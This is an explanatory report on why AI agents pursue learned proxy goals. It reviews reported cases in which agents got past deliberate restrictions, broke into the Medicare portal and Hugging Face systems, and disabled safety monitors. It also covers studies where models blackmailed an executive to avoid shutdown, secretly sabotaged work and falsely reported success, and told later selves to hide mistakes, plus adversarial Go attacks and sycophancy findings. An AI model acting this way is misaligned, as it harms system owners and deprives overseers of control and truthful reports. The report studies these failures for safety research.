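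Safety controls that check one action at a time are poorly suited to this problem. OpenAI found that each step of a long run can look acceptable even when the whole sequence leads to something no one would approve. In the example, someone reviewing a single merged complaint would see ordinary office work.

### A model that kept trying

OpenAI describes a general-purpose model that it built to work on its own for very long periods. The model had earlier disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. When OpenAI gave some staff monitored access, they observed unwanted behavior that the company's existing evaluations had not captured.

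Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction in their environment. The new one often kept trying and sometimes got around it. In one such case, the user had told the model to post its results from a public benchmark only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them on a public website. The model spent an hour on the obstacle and then submitted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task, which suggests that they had the same inclination but did not persist long enough for it to matter.

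Persistence has a large effect even when each attempt is unlikely to succeed. If every attempt to get past an obstacle has a 1 percent chance, a model that gives up after three attempts succeeds 3 percent of the time, while one that makes 300 attempts succeeds 95 percent of the time. A capable model also learns from its failures, so its chances may improve.

Training can easily fail to teach a model which obstacles to respect. If training runs end soon after the model gets stuck, its reward doesn't depend on what it would have done next. Longer runs do reward the model for getting past obstacles, but if nearly all of these are bugs, missing files and failed searches, then "finish the task" and "finish the task within the limits" lead to the same behavior. The two goals lead to different behavior when someone put the obstacle there on purpose, because a model that learned to finish the task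 will treat it as another bug.

OpenAI paused access and made several changes before restoring it. Besides training the model to remember instructions, it turned the incidents into new evaluations and found that improving the model's results on them made it behave more safely in use. It also added a monitor that reviews a run as a whole and can pause it, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing.

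OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged every action they missed to be low-severity. OpenAI saw no serious circumvention in the first few weeks after restoring access.

This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show which change helped most. A monitor can stop an action without changing the model's inclination to attempt it. The rerun also used situations from known incidents, so it offers less evidence about obstacles the model had not yet met. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behavior, and that developers need to release such models gradually.

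### Finishing the task or forgetting the instructions

These failures may occur because long-running models learn "finish the task" as a proxy for doing what the user wants, or because they forget restrictions. If a model has forgotten a restriction, reminding it should help, and it should break restrictions about equally often whether or not they block the task. If it is pursuing completion, its violations should be concentrated on restrictions that block the task, and it may break them even when it clearly remembers them.

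The best evidence for the proxy comes from one of OpenAI's incidents. The model described the control it was working around, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, so it cannot have forgotten the restriction. Spending an hour on a single obstacle is also hard to explain as forgetting, and it is unlike the inconsistent errors that Hägele and colleagues found in longer runs.

The submission to the public website is more ambiguous. The model may have lost track of the user's instruction after hours of work, then followed the benchmark's instructions because it had read them more recently. Persistence could also have contributed, if the model attempted the submission because it had forgotten the user's instruction and then succeeded because it kept trying.

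The memory training may have worked by reducing forgetting, by penalizing the proxy, or both. Training a model to remember an instruction probably also means rewarding it for following that instruction late in a long task. If some of those instructions made the task harder to finish, the training would have penalized the proxy. OpenAI did not describe the training in enough detail to separate the two effects.

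Neither explanation fits the controlled experiments very well. GPT-5 mini could have finished its programming tasks just as easily while obeying the efficiency instruction, so a drive to finish does not explain why it disobeyed. The violations were also too deliberate to be explained by forgetting. In the trading simulation, the agents' own past behavior influenced them more than the distance to their instructions did. In OpenAI's incidents, a fitness-seeker might also have behaved much like a model that wanted to finish the task.

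"Finish the task" therefore explains a few incidents at one company well, but it is a weak explanation for goal drift in general. Researchers could test it further by giving an agent a long task with a deliberate obstacle and repeating the relevant restriction just before the agent reaches it. If the agent then stops, it had probably forgotten the restriction. If it carries on, they could change the task so that getting past the obstacle no longer helps to finish it. An agent pursuing completion should then stop trying to get past the obstacle, while one with a habit of getting past obstacles should keep trying.

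## Real consequences instead of simulated ones

An agent harms nobody when it gets past a barrier in a sandbox, an isolated environment built for training or testing, but the same barrier on a live system may protect somebody's records.

A model that behaves well in tests may do harm in use for two reasons. It may recognize the test and adjust, for example by leaving a database alone because it predicts that someone will check. Or it may encounter real-world conditions that the simulation lacked, without ever considering whether it is in a test or in training. In deployment, other people own the systems it reaches, and a deleted file may stay deleted, whereas developers can reset a sandbox after every run. Real systems also respond to the agent's actions, so an administrator may lock it out, or a note it leaves may change what the next agent does.

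The second explanation is that the same action can be harmless in a simulation but harmful in deployment. This can apply even if the model has no evaluation awareness and acts the same way in both settings.

Testers can tell whether a model pursues completion or adjusts to tests by adding the missing feature to the sandbox. For example, they could add a restricted folder that the agent must open to finish its task. A model that pursues completion will open the folder even if it knows it is in a test, while one that adjusts to tests will open such a folder only when it believes the situation is real.

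Some models may fit neither description. In the year experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues' model refused 2027 questions because of a label, and an obviously invented company name could work the same way. A model that responded to such names would behave differently in tests without having a concept of a test.

### Obtaining data with and without permission

Suppose developers train an agent to look up statistics. The sandbox contains public pages and a restricted folder. An automatic checker gives a reward of 1 for the correct figure and 0 for anything else. The agent could learn the goal "obtain the data" or "obtain the data by permitted means."

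| Situation | "Obtain the data" | "Obtain the data within permission" |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox, public page works | Correct figure, reward 1 | Correct figure, reward 1 |
| Sandbox, public page broken | Takes the figure from the folder, reward 1 | Reports that it is unavailable, reward 0 |
| Public website, figure restricted | Breaks into someone else's server | Reports that it is unavailable |

If the public page works in all 1,000 training tasks, an agent with either goal earns 1,000. An agent with the first goal may sometimes take the figure from the folder because that is quicker, but the folder belongs to the developers, so the trespass harms no one and doesn't lower the reward. If the page is broken in 20 tasks, an agent with the first goal still earns 1,000, while an agent with the second earns 980. Training then favors trespass, although nobody meant to reward it.

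Suppose that 200 of the next 1,000 questions after release concern figures that a website's owner has restricted. The first goal leads to as many as 200 attempted intrusions, and the second leads to 200 honest reports of failure.

"Obtain the data" is a proxy the agent has learned if the developers would withhold the reward for an intrusion into someone else's server. If the same checker would still reward the correct figure, the specified goal was wrong from the start. With the 20 broken pages, the reward is wrong either way.

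OpenAI found real training tasks of this kind. In one, an agent had to publish a post on a simulated social media site and make it show a particular time, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself administrator powers, changed the time and received a positive reward. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks, but says the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every task has a legitimate solution.

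### Blackmail in a simulated company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which tested 16 models from several developers, is the best-known evidence that a model's view of its situation affects its behavior. In the main scenario, a model managed email at a fictional company. It read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Nobody told the model to use this information.

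Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. The researchers designed the scenario to leave few other ways of preventing the shutdown and placed the compromising email where the model would find it, so these rates do not predict how often blackmail would occur in an ordinary office.

In a separate experiment, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was in a test or a real deployment. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that it was in a test.

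If those statements reflect what the model believed, tests may greatly underestimate misbehavior in deployment. But the researchers did not assign the belief, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. A model already playing the part of a desperate AI may write that the situation is real because that fits the part. In that case, the inclination to blackmail would have produced the statement.

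A model's written reasoning can also omit what influenced its choice, so a model that never mentions a test may still respond to signs of one. The instruction made Claude Opus 4 raise a question it might not have considered otherwise, so its answer doesn't show what it would have believed without the instruction.

The result is also hard to reconcile with Kutasov and colleagues' explanation that Claude 4 treated such scenarios as dramatic stories. If so, a scenario that seems fictional should encourage misbehavior. The result and the explanation could both be right if the model distinguishes between a story, in which it plays a character, and a test, in which someone will judge it. A comparison that only separates "real" from "not real" would not reveal that distinction.

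### The 2026 follow-up

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for new failures in simulated workplaces. They wrote scenarios and had an AI auditor run them, while the model under study acted as an agent. When they found a striking failure in the transcripts, they reran that scenario 20 times with each of about a dozen models and had GPT-5.5 classify the results.

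The researchers had searched for failures and refined the scenarios against particular models, so the rates don't support a general ranking of models. Twenty runs is also a small sample. A model that never misbehaves in it could still have a true misbehavior rate of up to about 16 percent, using the researchers' 95 percent confidence interval.

In one scenario, the agent worked on an AI company's research team that was about to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. The agent's own earlier messages objected to this. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. In one run it made the experiment do nothing, then reported that the experiment had completed successfully. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models never interfered secretly, but in 2 to 13 of their 20 runs, they blocked or changed the work without authorization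 and told the team.

In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the scenario might be a test. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. The samples are too small to establish much, but there is no sign of the large drop in misbehavior that Claude Opus 4 showed when it mentioned a test.

In another scenario, the founder of a failing startup wanted to hide a $35,000 payment to himself from investors. DeepSeek V4 altered company records in all 20 runs and GPT-5.5 did so in 13, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. In some runs GPT-5.5 went to the opposite extreme and warned people from the founder's laptop, once after he had told it to stop. Such a warning has no consequences outside the simulation, but a real agent that had misjudged the founder could not take back what it had told his investors.

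The researchers also found agents that coached people to disclose confidential information, and models that chose labels based on what the labels would lead to. The labeling experiment is the most informative here because the researchers controlled what consequences the models expected. Each model read transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, and had to label them compliant or non-compliant. The correct label was always non-compliant. In one version of the prompt, the models were told that developers would train future models away from behavior labeled non-compliant, while in a reversed version this applied to behavior labeled compliant.

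Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86 percent of the time with the first version, 17 percent with the reversed version and 28 percent with no stated consequence. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 74 to 3 percent when the researchers reversed the consequence. Models from other developers gave far fewer wrong labels, but the transcripts concerned values that Claude models in particular tend to defend.

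Mythos Preview's rate with the first version fell to 7 percent under a stricter definition of compliance, mainly because the model usually declined to give a label. When the researchers restored the original definition and let models formally abstain, some Claude models still gave the wrong label. Sonnet 4.6 did so in 27 percent of cases.

The transcripts were the same throughout, so the stated consequence must have caused the difference. This is good evidence that expected consequences can change a model's choice. But these models were reasoning about training, which a model with a simple proxy goal does not do, so the experiment provides little evidence about models that do not think about consequences.

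### The Medicare portal

Several of OpenAI's agents caused real effects during training and testing in 2026. So an agent that correctly believes it is being tested may still be wrong to assume that its actions will have no real effects.

In June, OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research medical spending in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health insurance program.

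OpenAI told the agency in an email, quoted by Information Age, that the model had found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without an account or password. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records or deleted anything. In a statement quoted in IT Pro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*, the company said its models had been looking up answers for an internal evaluation and "took actions we did not intend."

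Australian ministers described the portal's refusals as a clear "no" and the practical impact as minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent may have understood the refusals and gone ahead anyway to get the data. It may have mistaken them for technical faults, like the broken pages in the sandbox example. Or it may have thought the portal was part of the exercise. OpenAI's email describes what the agent did on the server but not why.

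Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports the same uncertainty about an incident during testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute was not sure when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario. The institute had not told the models to stay off the internet.

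The explanation that agents mistake refusals for faults is less convincing in another case. Origo, a Hungarian news site, reports that the security researcher Rowan Howard-Jones found that agents linked to OpenAI had probed a United Nations trade statistics system more than 16,000 times between April and June. They seem to have been looking for economic data that was already public. At one point they acted as if a filter were blocking their requests and tried to get around it, although no such filter existed. An agent that does this is treating the obstacle as possibly deliberate rather than only as a fault.

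### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit security flaws, and had reduced its usual safeguards to measure their full abilities. In each task, an agent had to attack software provided for the test and retrieve a piece of text called a flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents, mostly running an unreleased research model, left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

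The agents were supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found one another through an improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 percent of all tasks but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

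At least some agents knew that Hugging Face was not part of the exercise. One noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and that the target was an unrelated outside service, but gave the goal of finding a solution as a reason to continue. Another recognized that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused. Within six minutes, a different agent posted an instruction to go ahead, which an agent tested in true isolation would not have received.

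Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls the intrusion a textbook example of an AI pursuing success at its task in unintended ways. OpenAI's account partly supports this, since training had rewarded similar shortcuts and the agents attempted them more often as training went on. But a goal of obtaining the flag cannot explain the whole incident, because the agents had already worked out how to produce the flags. They kept going because they mistakenly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags.

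OpenAI describes the search for solutions online as a primary driver of the incident, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The researchers read far more of the agents' reasoning than outsiders usually can, although they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. If Wijk and colleagues are right, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were closer to fitness-seekers than to models with an innocent proxy. The attacking agents also knew they were in a test, and this did not make them behave better.

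OpenAI later built an evaluation of how often a model compromises infrastructure during these tasks. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the system prompt and agent software that customers use. That system prompt encourages models to stay within bounds, which may fully explain the drop. But it also makes the situation look less like a research test, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the drop came from the instruction.

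### Smaller incidents

IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) and Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* summarize six further reports that OpenAI published in September. The first four rows below come from these reports, and the last describes a September 20 training run covered by Origo. The final column lists possible explanations for what the agent did.

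| Task | Boundary crossed | Explanations that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Find earnings figures for a California county | Used an exposed access key without authorization, then invented figures and attributed them to the requested source | Pursuit of a finished answer, or of a grader's approval |
| List large lakes, with a browser citation | Already had the answer, but uploaded its own file to the internet in order to cite it | Pursuit of the required format, or failure to see an upload as something that needs permission |
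| Build a spreadsheet with other agents | Put the workbook on a public service after a faulty set-up kept the agents from sharing files | Pursuit of completion, or a mistaken belief that the service was acceptable |
| Continue a long task from its own summary | Told its later self to hide mistakes from the user | Pursuit of apparent success, or deliberate reward-seeking |
| Identify a person from public information | Obtained internet access that OpenAI had not allowed and consulted an outside chatbot | Pursuit of the answer, or treatment of the restriction as a fault |

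Most of these agents had met an obstacle to finishing, so a learned goal of finishing the task is a natural explanation for their behavior. That explanation does not fit one of the September reports well. In that case, an unreleased model inserted unrelated instructions into 27 of its own task summaries, including one to ignore the developers' messages. OpenAI saw no obvious way this could have earned more reward, and a proxy goal normally survives training because pursuing it earns more reward.

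OpenAI cautions that individual reports do not measure how often such behavior occurs, and it gave rates for only some of them. In training, it detected instructions to conceal mistakes or misbehavior in 2.15 percent of the summaries it monitored from GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.27 percent of those from GPT-6 Astra. In October, OpenAI reported that two agents had disabled or weakened safety monitoring during coding jobs. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, the company had not determined whether the agents were overzealous in following instructions or inclined to evade monitoring.

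The published cases are not a complete record either. Agents spent about two months using DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language programming wiki, as a message board, according to Fortune (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI had chosen not to disclose the case because it resembled others it had already shared. The edits changed someone else's website and stayed there for other agents to read, whereas a note left in a sandbox can disappear with the sandbox.

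Outsiders often have too little information to choose between explanations. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* notes that public accounts of some incidents are too brief to interpret easily. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and share them with investigators. Logs would show whether the Medicare agent mentioned the refusals, but they would not prove what it believed, for the same reasons that Claude Opus 4's statements did not. Rerunning the task in a copy of the portal, with an explicit notice that access was forbidden, would be more informative. If the agent stopped, it had probably misunderstood the refusals.

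### Choices that are hard to sample

Developers cannot teach an agent not to destroy a hospital's records by letting it destroy real ones repeatedly. High-stakes choices are also rare in ordinary work. If they arise once in a million tasks, a training run of 100,000 ordinary tasks has less than a 10 percent chance of including one.

The harm may also become known too late for training to use it. OpenAI's security team documented the Medicare intrusion in August, almost two months after it happened, and the agency learned of it in September. A checker that scored the agent's answer when it finished in June could not have used this information.

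Simulation solves some of these problems. Developers can generate as many rare choices as they like, and they can penalize a simulated trespass even though it hurts nobody. In the sandbox example, they could give a reward of 1 for an honest report when the public page is broken and 0 for taking the figure from the folder. An agent pursuing "obtain the data within permission" would then earn 1,000 over the 1,000 tasks, while one pursuing "obtain the data" would earn at most 980. The checker would have to examine how the agent got the figure as well as whether it was correct. The agent might also learn to respect only barriers that look like the restricted folder, so the developers would need to vary the barriers.

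A simulation can contain only the responses that its designers, or a model acting for them, think of. OpenAI's designers expected separate runs to be independent, and did not anticipate that an agent would leave notes for other agents in a service meant for installing software. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) argues that some failures appear only when a model meets the full range of real use. Replaying recorded conversations makes a test more realistic, but once the model departs from the recording, someone has to invent what happens next.

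Developers can learn about real responses by letting a system take real actions that they can still undo. The company with the support assistant could let it issue refunds but hold each payment for a day so that staff could cancel the wrong ones. The assistant would still deal with real customers, some of whom would complain or try again. Developers cannot recall data that an agent has sent to a stranger, so for such actions they still have to rely on simulation or withhold permission.

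## Users who search for failures

A minority of users try to make a model fail, and others push so hard for a particular answer that they have much the same effect.

An *adversary*, meaning anyone who looks for inputs on which the model fails, picks situations because the proxy and the intended goal disagree there. The other shifts happen for reasons that have little to do with what the model has learned. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call the share of distinguishing situations α in training and β in deployment. With an adversary, β can get close to one even if α was tiny.

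### Average and worst-case failure

Suppose the proxy and the intended goal disagree on one input in ten million. If ordinary users send a million inputs, the chance that at least one exposes the disagreement is 1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000, or about 10 percent. A developer who ran a million ordinary tests would probably miss the disagreement.

A user who searches for failures may need far fewer attempts to find one than a user who tries inputs at random. Suppose an input consists of seven choices with ten options each, and only one of the ten million combinations makes the model fail. Trying combinations at random takes ten million attempts on average. But if the model's response shows whether each choice is right, the searcher can settle one choice at a time and needs at most 70 attempts. Real models' responses rarely reveal that much, but a faint signal can still shorten the search a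 lot. Without any signal, the searcher does little better than a user who tries inputs at random.

The danger from an adversary therefore depends on how many attempts they get and how much each response reveals, and an average failure rate includes neither. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) forecasts the worst of many queries with the same kind of calculation as the 10 percent figure above, assuming that the queries come independently from a fixed distribution. The forecast is useful for ordinary traffic, but it can greatly underestimate the risk from an adversary, who does not draw queries from that distribution.

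*When Actions Disappear* (2026) took agents that had learned simple games by playing against themselves and blocked some of their actions, chosen either by an adversary or at random. In one family of poker games, the adversary's advantage over random blocking was 2.2 times in a version with 50 states and 4.8 times in one with 5,531. These games are tiny compared with the tasks language models perform, but the trend suggests that a more complex task gives an adversary more to exploit.

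### The ring on the Go board

The best-documented case comes from Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid. A player captures a connected group of stones by filling all its *liberties*, the empty points next to it. KataGo, a leading open-source program, learned mostly by playing itself and is far stronger than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then examines possible continuations. The number of *visits* measures how much KataGo searches before each move.

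Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The program could query KataGo's network about any position but could not see the network's weights. It played early, weak versions of KataGo first and moved on to stronger ones as it improved, because it would have learned little from losing every game.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13 percent as much computing power as KataGo's. The researchers then added a rule against early passing, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

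The researchers repeated the attack on the patched version of KataGo, and the new adversary found a different weakness. It induced KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then captured it. This adversary won 97 percent of games against the standard KataGo at 4,096 visits, a superhuman setting, and 72 percent at 10 million visits, where one move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

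The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it must have been exploiting specific weaknesses in KataGo. People had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited either weakness before.

David Wu, who created KataGo, proposed an explanation in the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. The network may count a group's liberties by passing partial totals from each stone to its neighbors. This works on a group that branches like a tree, because every path comes to an end. On a ring, the totals can keep going around, so the network counts the same liberties again. A ring with 5 liberties might appear to have 10 or 15, so a group that is about to die looks safe.

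Wu estimates that such large rings occur naturally in fewer than 0.1 percent of games. Posting as lightvector in *Ars Technica article about go*, he adds that the group often survives even when the count is wrong, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn a harder method. The best evidence for his account is that the misjudgment disappears when someone edits the position to break the ring but keeps the surrounded stones surrounded. He was only a little over 70 percent confident, and he had no direct confirmation from inside the network.

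Strictly speaking, KataGo's error was in how it rated positions, not in its goal, which was always to win. But its search steers toward positions that the network rates highly, so a mistaken rating works much like a proxy goal. The rating matched real safety in nearly all of training, but the adversary led the game into positions where it did not.

Other programs had the same flaw. The adversary beat Leela Zero in 6.1 percent of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5 percent without training against either program. A player that loses to amateurs should almost never beat a superhuman program, so even these rates are high. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games. According to *Human games*, he won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot on a public server and 6 of 9 against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. An attacker could therefore work out a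 strategy on a public system and use it on a private one that learned in a similar way.

### How later defenses held up

Beginning in December 2022, 0.08 percent of the practice games in KataGo's training run started from positions with rings. The original adversary's results got steadily worse, until it won none of 50 games against one of the new networks at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the defended networks, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits.

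Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own training on hand-picked positions, which had continued in the meantime. The second alternated between training an attacker and training the defender for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which passes information mainly between neighboring points, with a *transformer*, in which any part of the board can directly influence any other.

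| Defense | Games lost to earlier attacks | Games lost to newly trained attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions | None against the original adversary | 91% at 512 visits; 56% at 65,536 visits for a later version of KataGo |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | A low single-digit percentage | 81% at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 |
| Transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

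The transformer's losses are evidence against the part of Wu's explanation that attributes the failures to convolutional networks. The other part, that rings are too rare in self-play for the network to learn about them, is consistent with all three results.

Nearly all the successful new attacks still used a ring, but they differed in its size, its position and the stones inside it. Human players find these differences subtle and can defend against all the versions about equally easily. The defended networks seem to have learned to handle particular rings but not the general pattern they share.

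The defenses did increase the computing power needed for attacks. The attack that won 81 percent of games against the nine-round defender became nearly useless when that defender searched more. However, the attacker from the ninth round still won 42 percent of games at 65,536 visits, and training it took about a quarter of the computing power used for the defender.

More recent networks seem to resist attacks better, although the published figures mostly concern old attacks. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues combined convolutional and transformer layers and reduced the attack's success from 70 to 24 percent on 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues. A new adversary might succeed more often against that network, as new adversaries did against the others. KataGo has since moved to transformers, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are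 here* reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, David Wu says KataGo now judges the vast majority of the old problem positions correctly. But he considers the underlying problem unsolved, because rings can combine with other features of a position in too many ways to cover with examples.

### Abilities that reach further than safety training

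Language models have a similar gap between what they can do and what their safety training covered. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) credits Wei and colleagues with the idea, called *mismatched generalization*. A model learns language and reasoning from an enormous range of text, so it can apply them to almost any subject or phrasing. Safety training uses much less data, and the model may learn only the patterns in that data. It can then understand a harmful request and carry it out instead of refusing.

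Wei and colleagues distinguish mismatched generalization from *competing objectives*, in which a request appeals to helpfulness strongly enough to outweigh safety, as when a harmful question is presented as homework. More safety data of the same kind might not help with either problem, but mismatched generalization could also get worse as models become more capable, because each new ability adds inputs that the model can act on and that safety training has to cover. The models that refused requests in chat but carried them out with tools may have had safety training that didn't extend to tool use.

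*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) found evidence of the mismatch in a controlled comparison of models trained to imitate either a safe or an unsafe teacher. One experiment used simulated quadcopters, and the other used a language-model agent that manages customer records. On the training tasks, the quadcopter models imitated both teachers equally well, with an error of 0.1, and the language models' errors were similar (1.38 for the safe teacher and 1.00 for the unsafe one). On new tasks, the models were considerably worse at imitating the safe teacher than the unsafe one. A low training error therefore did not mean that the safe behavior would carry over to new tasks as well as the skill.

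*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Researchers trained agents to respect limits on what they were authorized to do, then changed the setting, the documents and the wording of the permission. The trained agents still committed fewer profitable violations. They also coped when the limit applied to each account separately instead of to all accounts together. When the researchers expanded the permission, the agents used the extra permission, so they had not simply learned to do less.

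These results may differ because *Shortcuts and Boundaries* changed how authorization was presented but kept its meaning mostly the same. If a new task changes what counts as safe, the model has more to infer. Researchers chose the new situations in both studies, and an adversary who can choose any situation should find more failures. The mismatch therefore persists in 2026, but it is partial, and its size depends on what changes.

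### Users who insist

A user who keeps telling a model that it is wrong may sincerely believe it, but each objection is still another attempt to change the answer, and the user can adapt it to the model's last reply. *SPINE* (2026) simulates such objections in conversations of up to 25 turns, whereas earlier tests used short exchanges or mostly fixed scripts.

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to side with the user at the expense of accuracy. If people reward the answers they like, accurate answers will usually win approval in training, but when a user is confidently wrong, the answer that wins approval is an inaccurate one. "Win approval" is therefore an obvious candidate for the proxy goal behind sycophancy.

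*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) provides some of the best evidence that this explanation is incomplete. The researchers put a correct or incorrect verdict into the assistant's earlier reply. The user then either stated the opposite opinion or made a neutral remark about having looked at the question again that evening. The neutral remark is an important control because models often change a verdict without any pressure. After the first stage of pre-training, OLMo-3 7B abandoned the verdict with an average probability of 0.46 following the neutral remark.

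In the finished base model, an opposing opinion raised the probability of a change by 0.54 compared with the neutral remark. The model had not yet been post-trained or rewarded for pleasing people, so it presumably learned the tendency from text, perhaps because people in written conversations often give way. Post-training could still strengthen the tendency, since reinforcement learning favors whatever already earns reward.

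Another way to test the explanation is to have the user object without suggesting a different answer. A model whose learned goal is approval might be expected to change its answer whenever the user is displeased. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), such objections changed 38.6 percent of answers from Llama 3.1 8B, about as many as a stated wrong opinion did (32.8 percent). They changed only 10.7 percent for Mistral 7B and 0.8 percent for Gemma 2 9B, less than in any condition where the user gave an opinion. Those two models may mostly adopt whatever answer the user mentions. But a model with approval as its goal could also please a user more easily when the user has named an answer, so the comparison doesn't rule out that proxy goal.

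Changing an answer when a user objects can also be the right thing to do. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when a model has no room to finish reasoning, abandoning right answers and correcting wrong ones look like results of a single tendency to change the answer. With room to reason, the two separate, and self-correction becomes the larger effect. This is hard to explain if the model has only learned to seek approval, because the user objects just as much to a right answer as to a wrong one.

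Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and pushback makes it abandon 10 percent of its right answers and correct half of its wrong ones. It loses 8 right answers and gains 10, so its score rises to 82. If it had started with 90 right answers, the same rates would lose 9 and gain 5, and its score would fall to 86. A benchmark that reports only how often a model abandons right answers would show 10 percent in both cases, even though pushback improves the score in one and lowers it in the other.

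Reasoning does not always protect a model, though. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five models that handle images and text, and found that Mistral Small 4's reasoning yielded in 61 percent of cases under a single message and 57 percent over several turns. Only Mistral Small 4 and Grok 4.2 yielded less over several turns than under a single message.

*SWAY* (2026) found that telling models not to be sycophantic can also backfire. With that instruction, Llama agreed with users more, while Claude Haiku and Claude Opus overcorrected and became more likely to disagree than without it. A model that seeks approval might disagree because the instruction implies that disagreement is welcome, but a model that follows instructions too literally would do the same.

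On this evidence, the goal "win approval" explains at most part of the behavior, and a habit of deferring to stated opinions explains much of it. Researchers could tell the two apart by having a user state a wrong opinion and add that they admire people who stand their ground. A model seeking approval should then keep its answer, while a model with the habit should still defer.

### Does adversarial training repair the goal?

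Carlsmith expects *adversarial training*, in which developers find a model's failures and train them away, to remove ordinary proxies. The Go experiments partly support this, because defending against any fixed attack took little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the defender. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, and that faster ways of generating varied attacks would help.

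Training against one kind of pressure can also improve a model's resistance to others. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) used reinforcement learning to make five models less sycophantic, then tested them on forms of pressure absent from training. Sycophancy fell by 15 to 17 percentage points when a user hinted at an answer before the model responded, but by only 0 to 4 points when a user objected afterwards. If the training had removed a general desire for approval, both kinds of sycophancy should have fallen substantially, unless the models showed little of the second kind to begin with.

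*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a partial repair of a neural network that identifies errors in quantum computers. Adversarial training reduced an attacker's success rate from 91.2 to 16.2 percent, while accuracy on ordinary data fell from about 96 to 94.5 percent. Successful attacks on the network's weakest point dropped by 96 percent, but a new attacker, trained afterward, found another weak point that the first had not exploited.

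Commercial language models can show the same unevenness. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), one update more than halved the measured exposure in one category of harm but left the model much easier to persuade overall. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness, describes a long cycle in which each defense counters particular attacks and new attacks then get around it.

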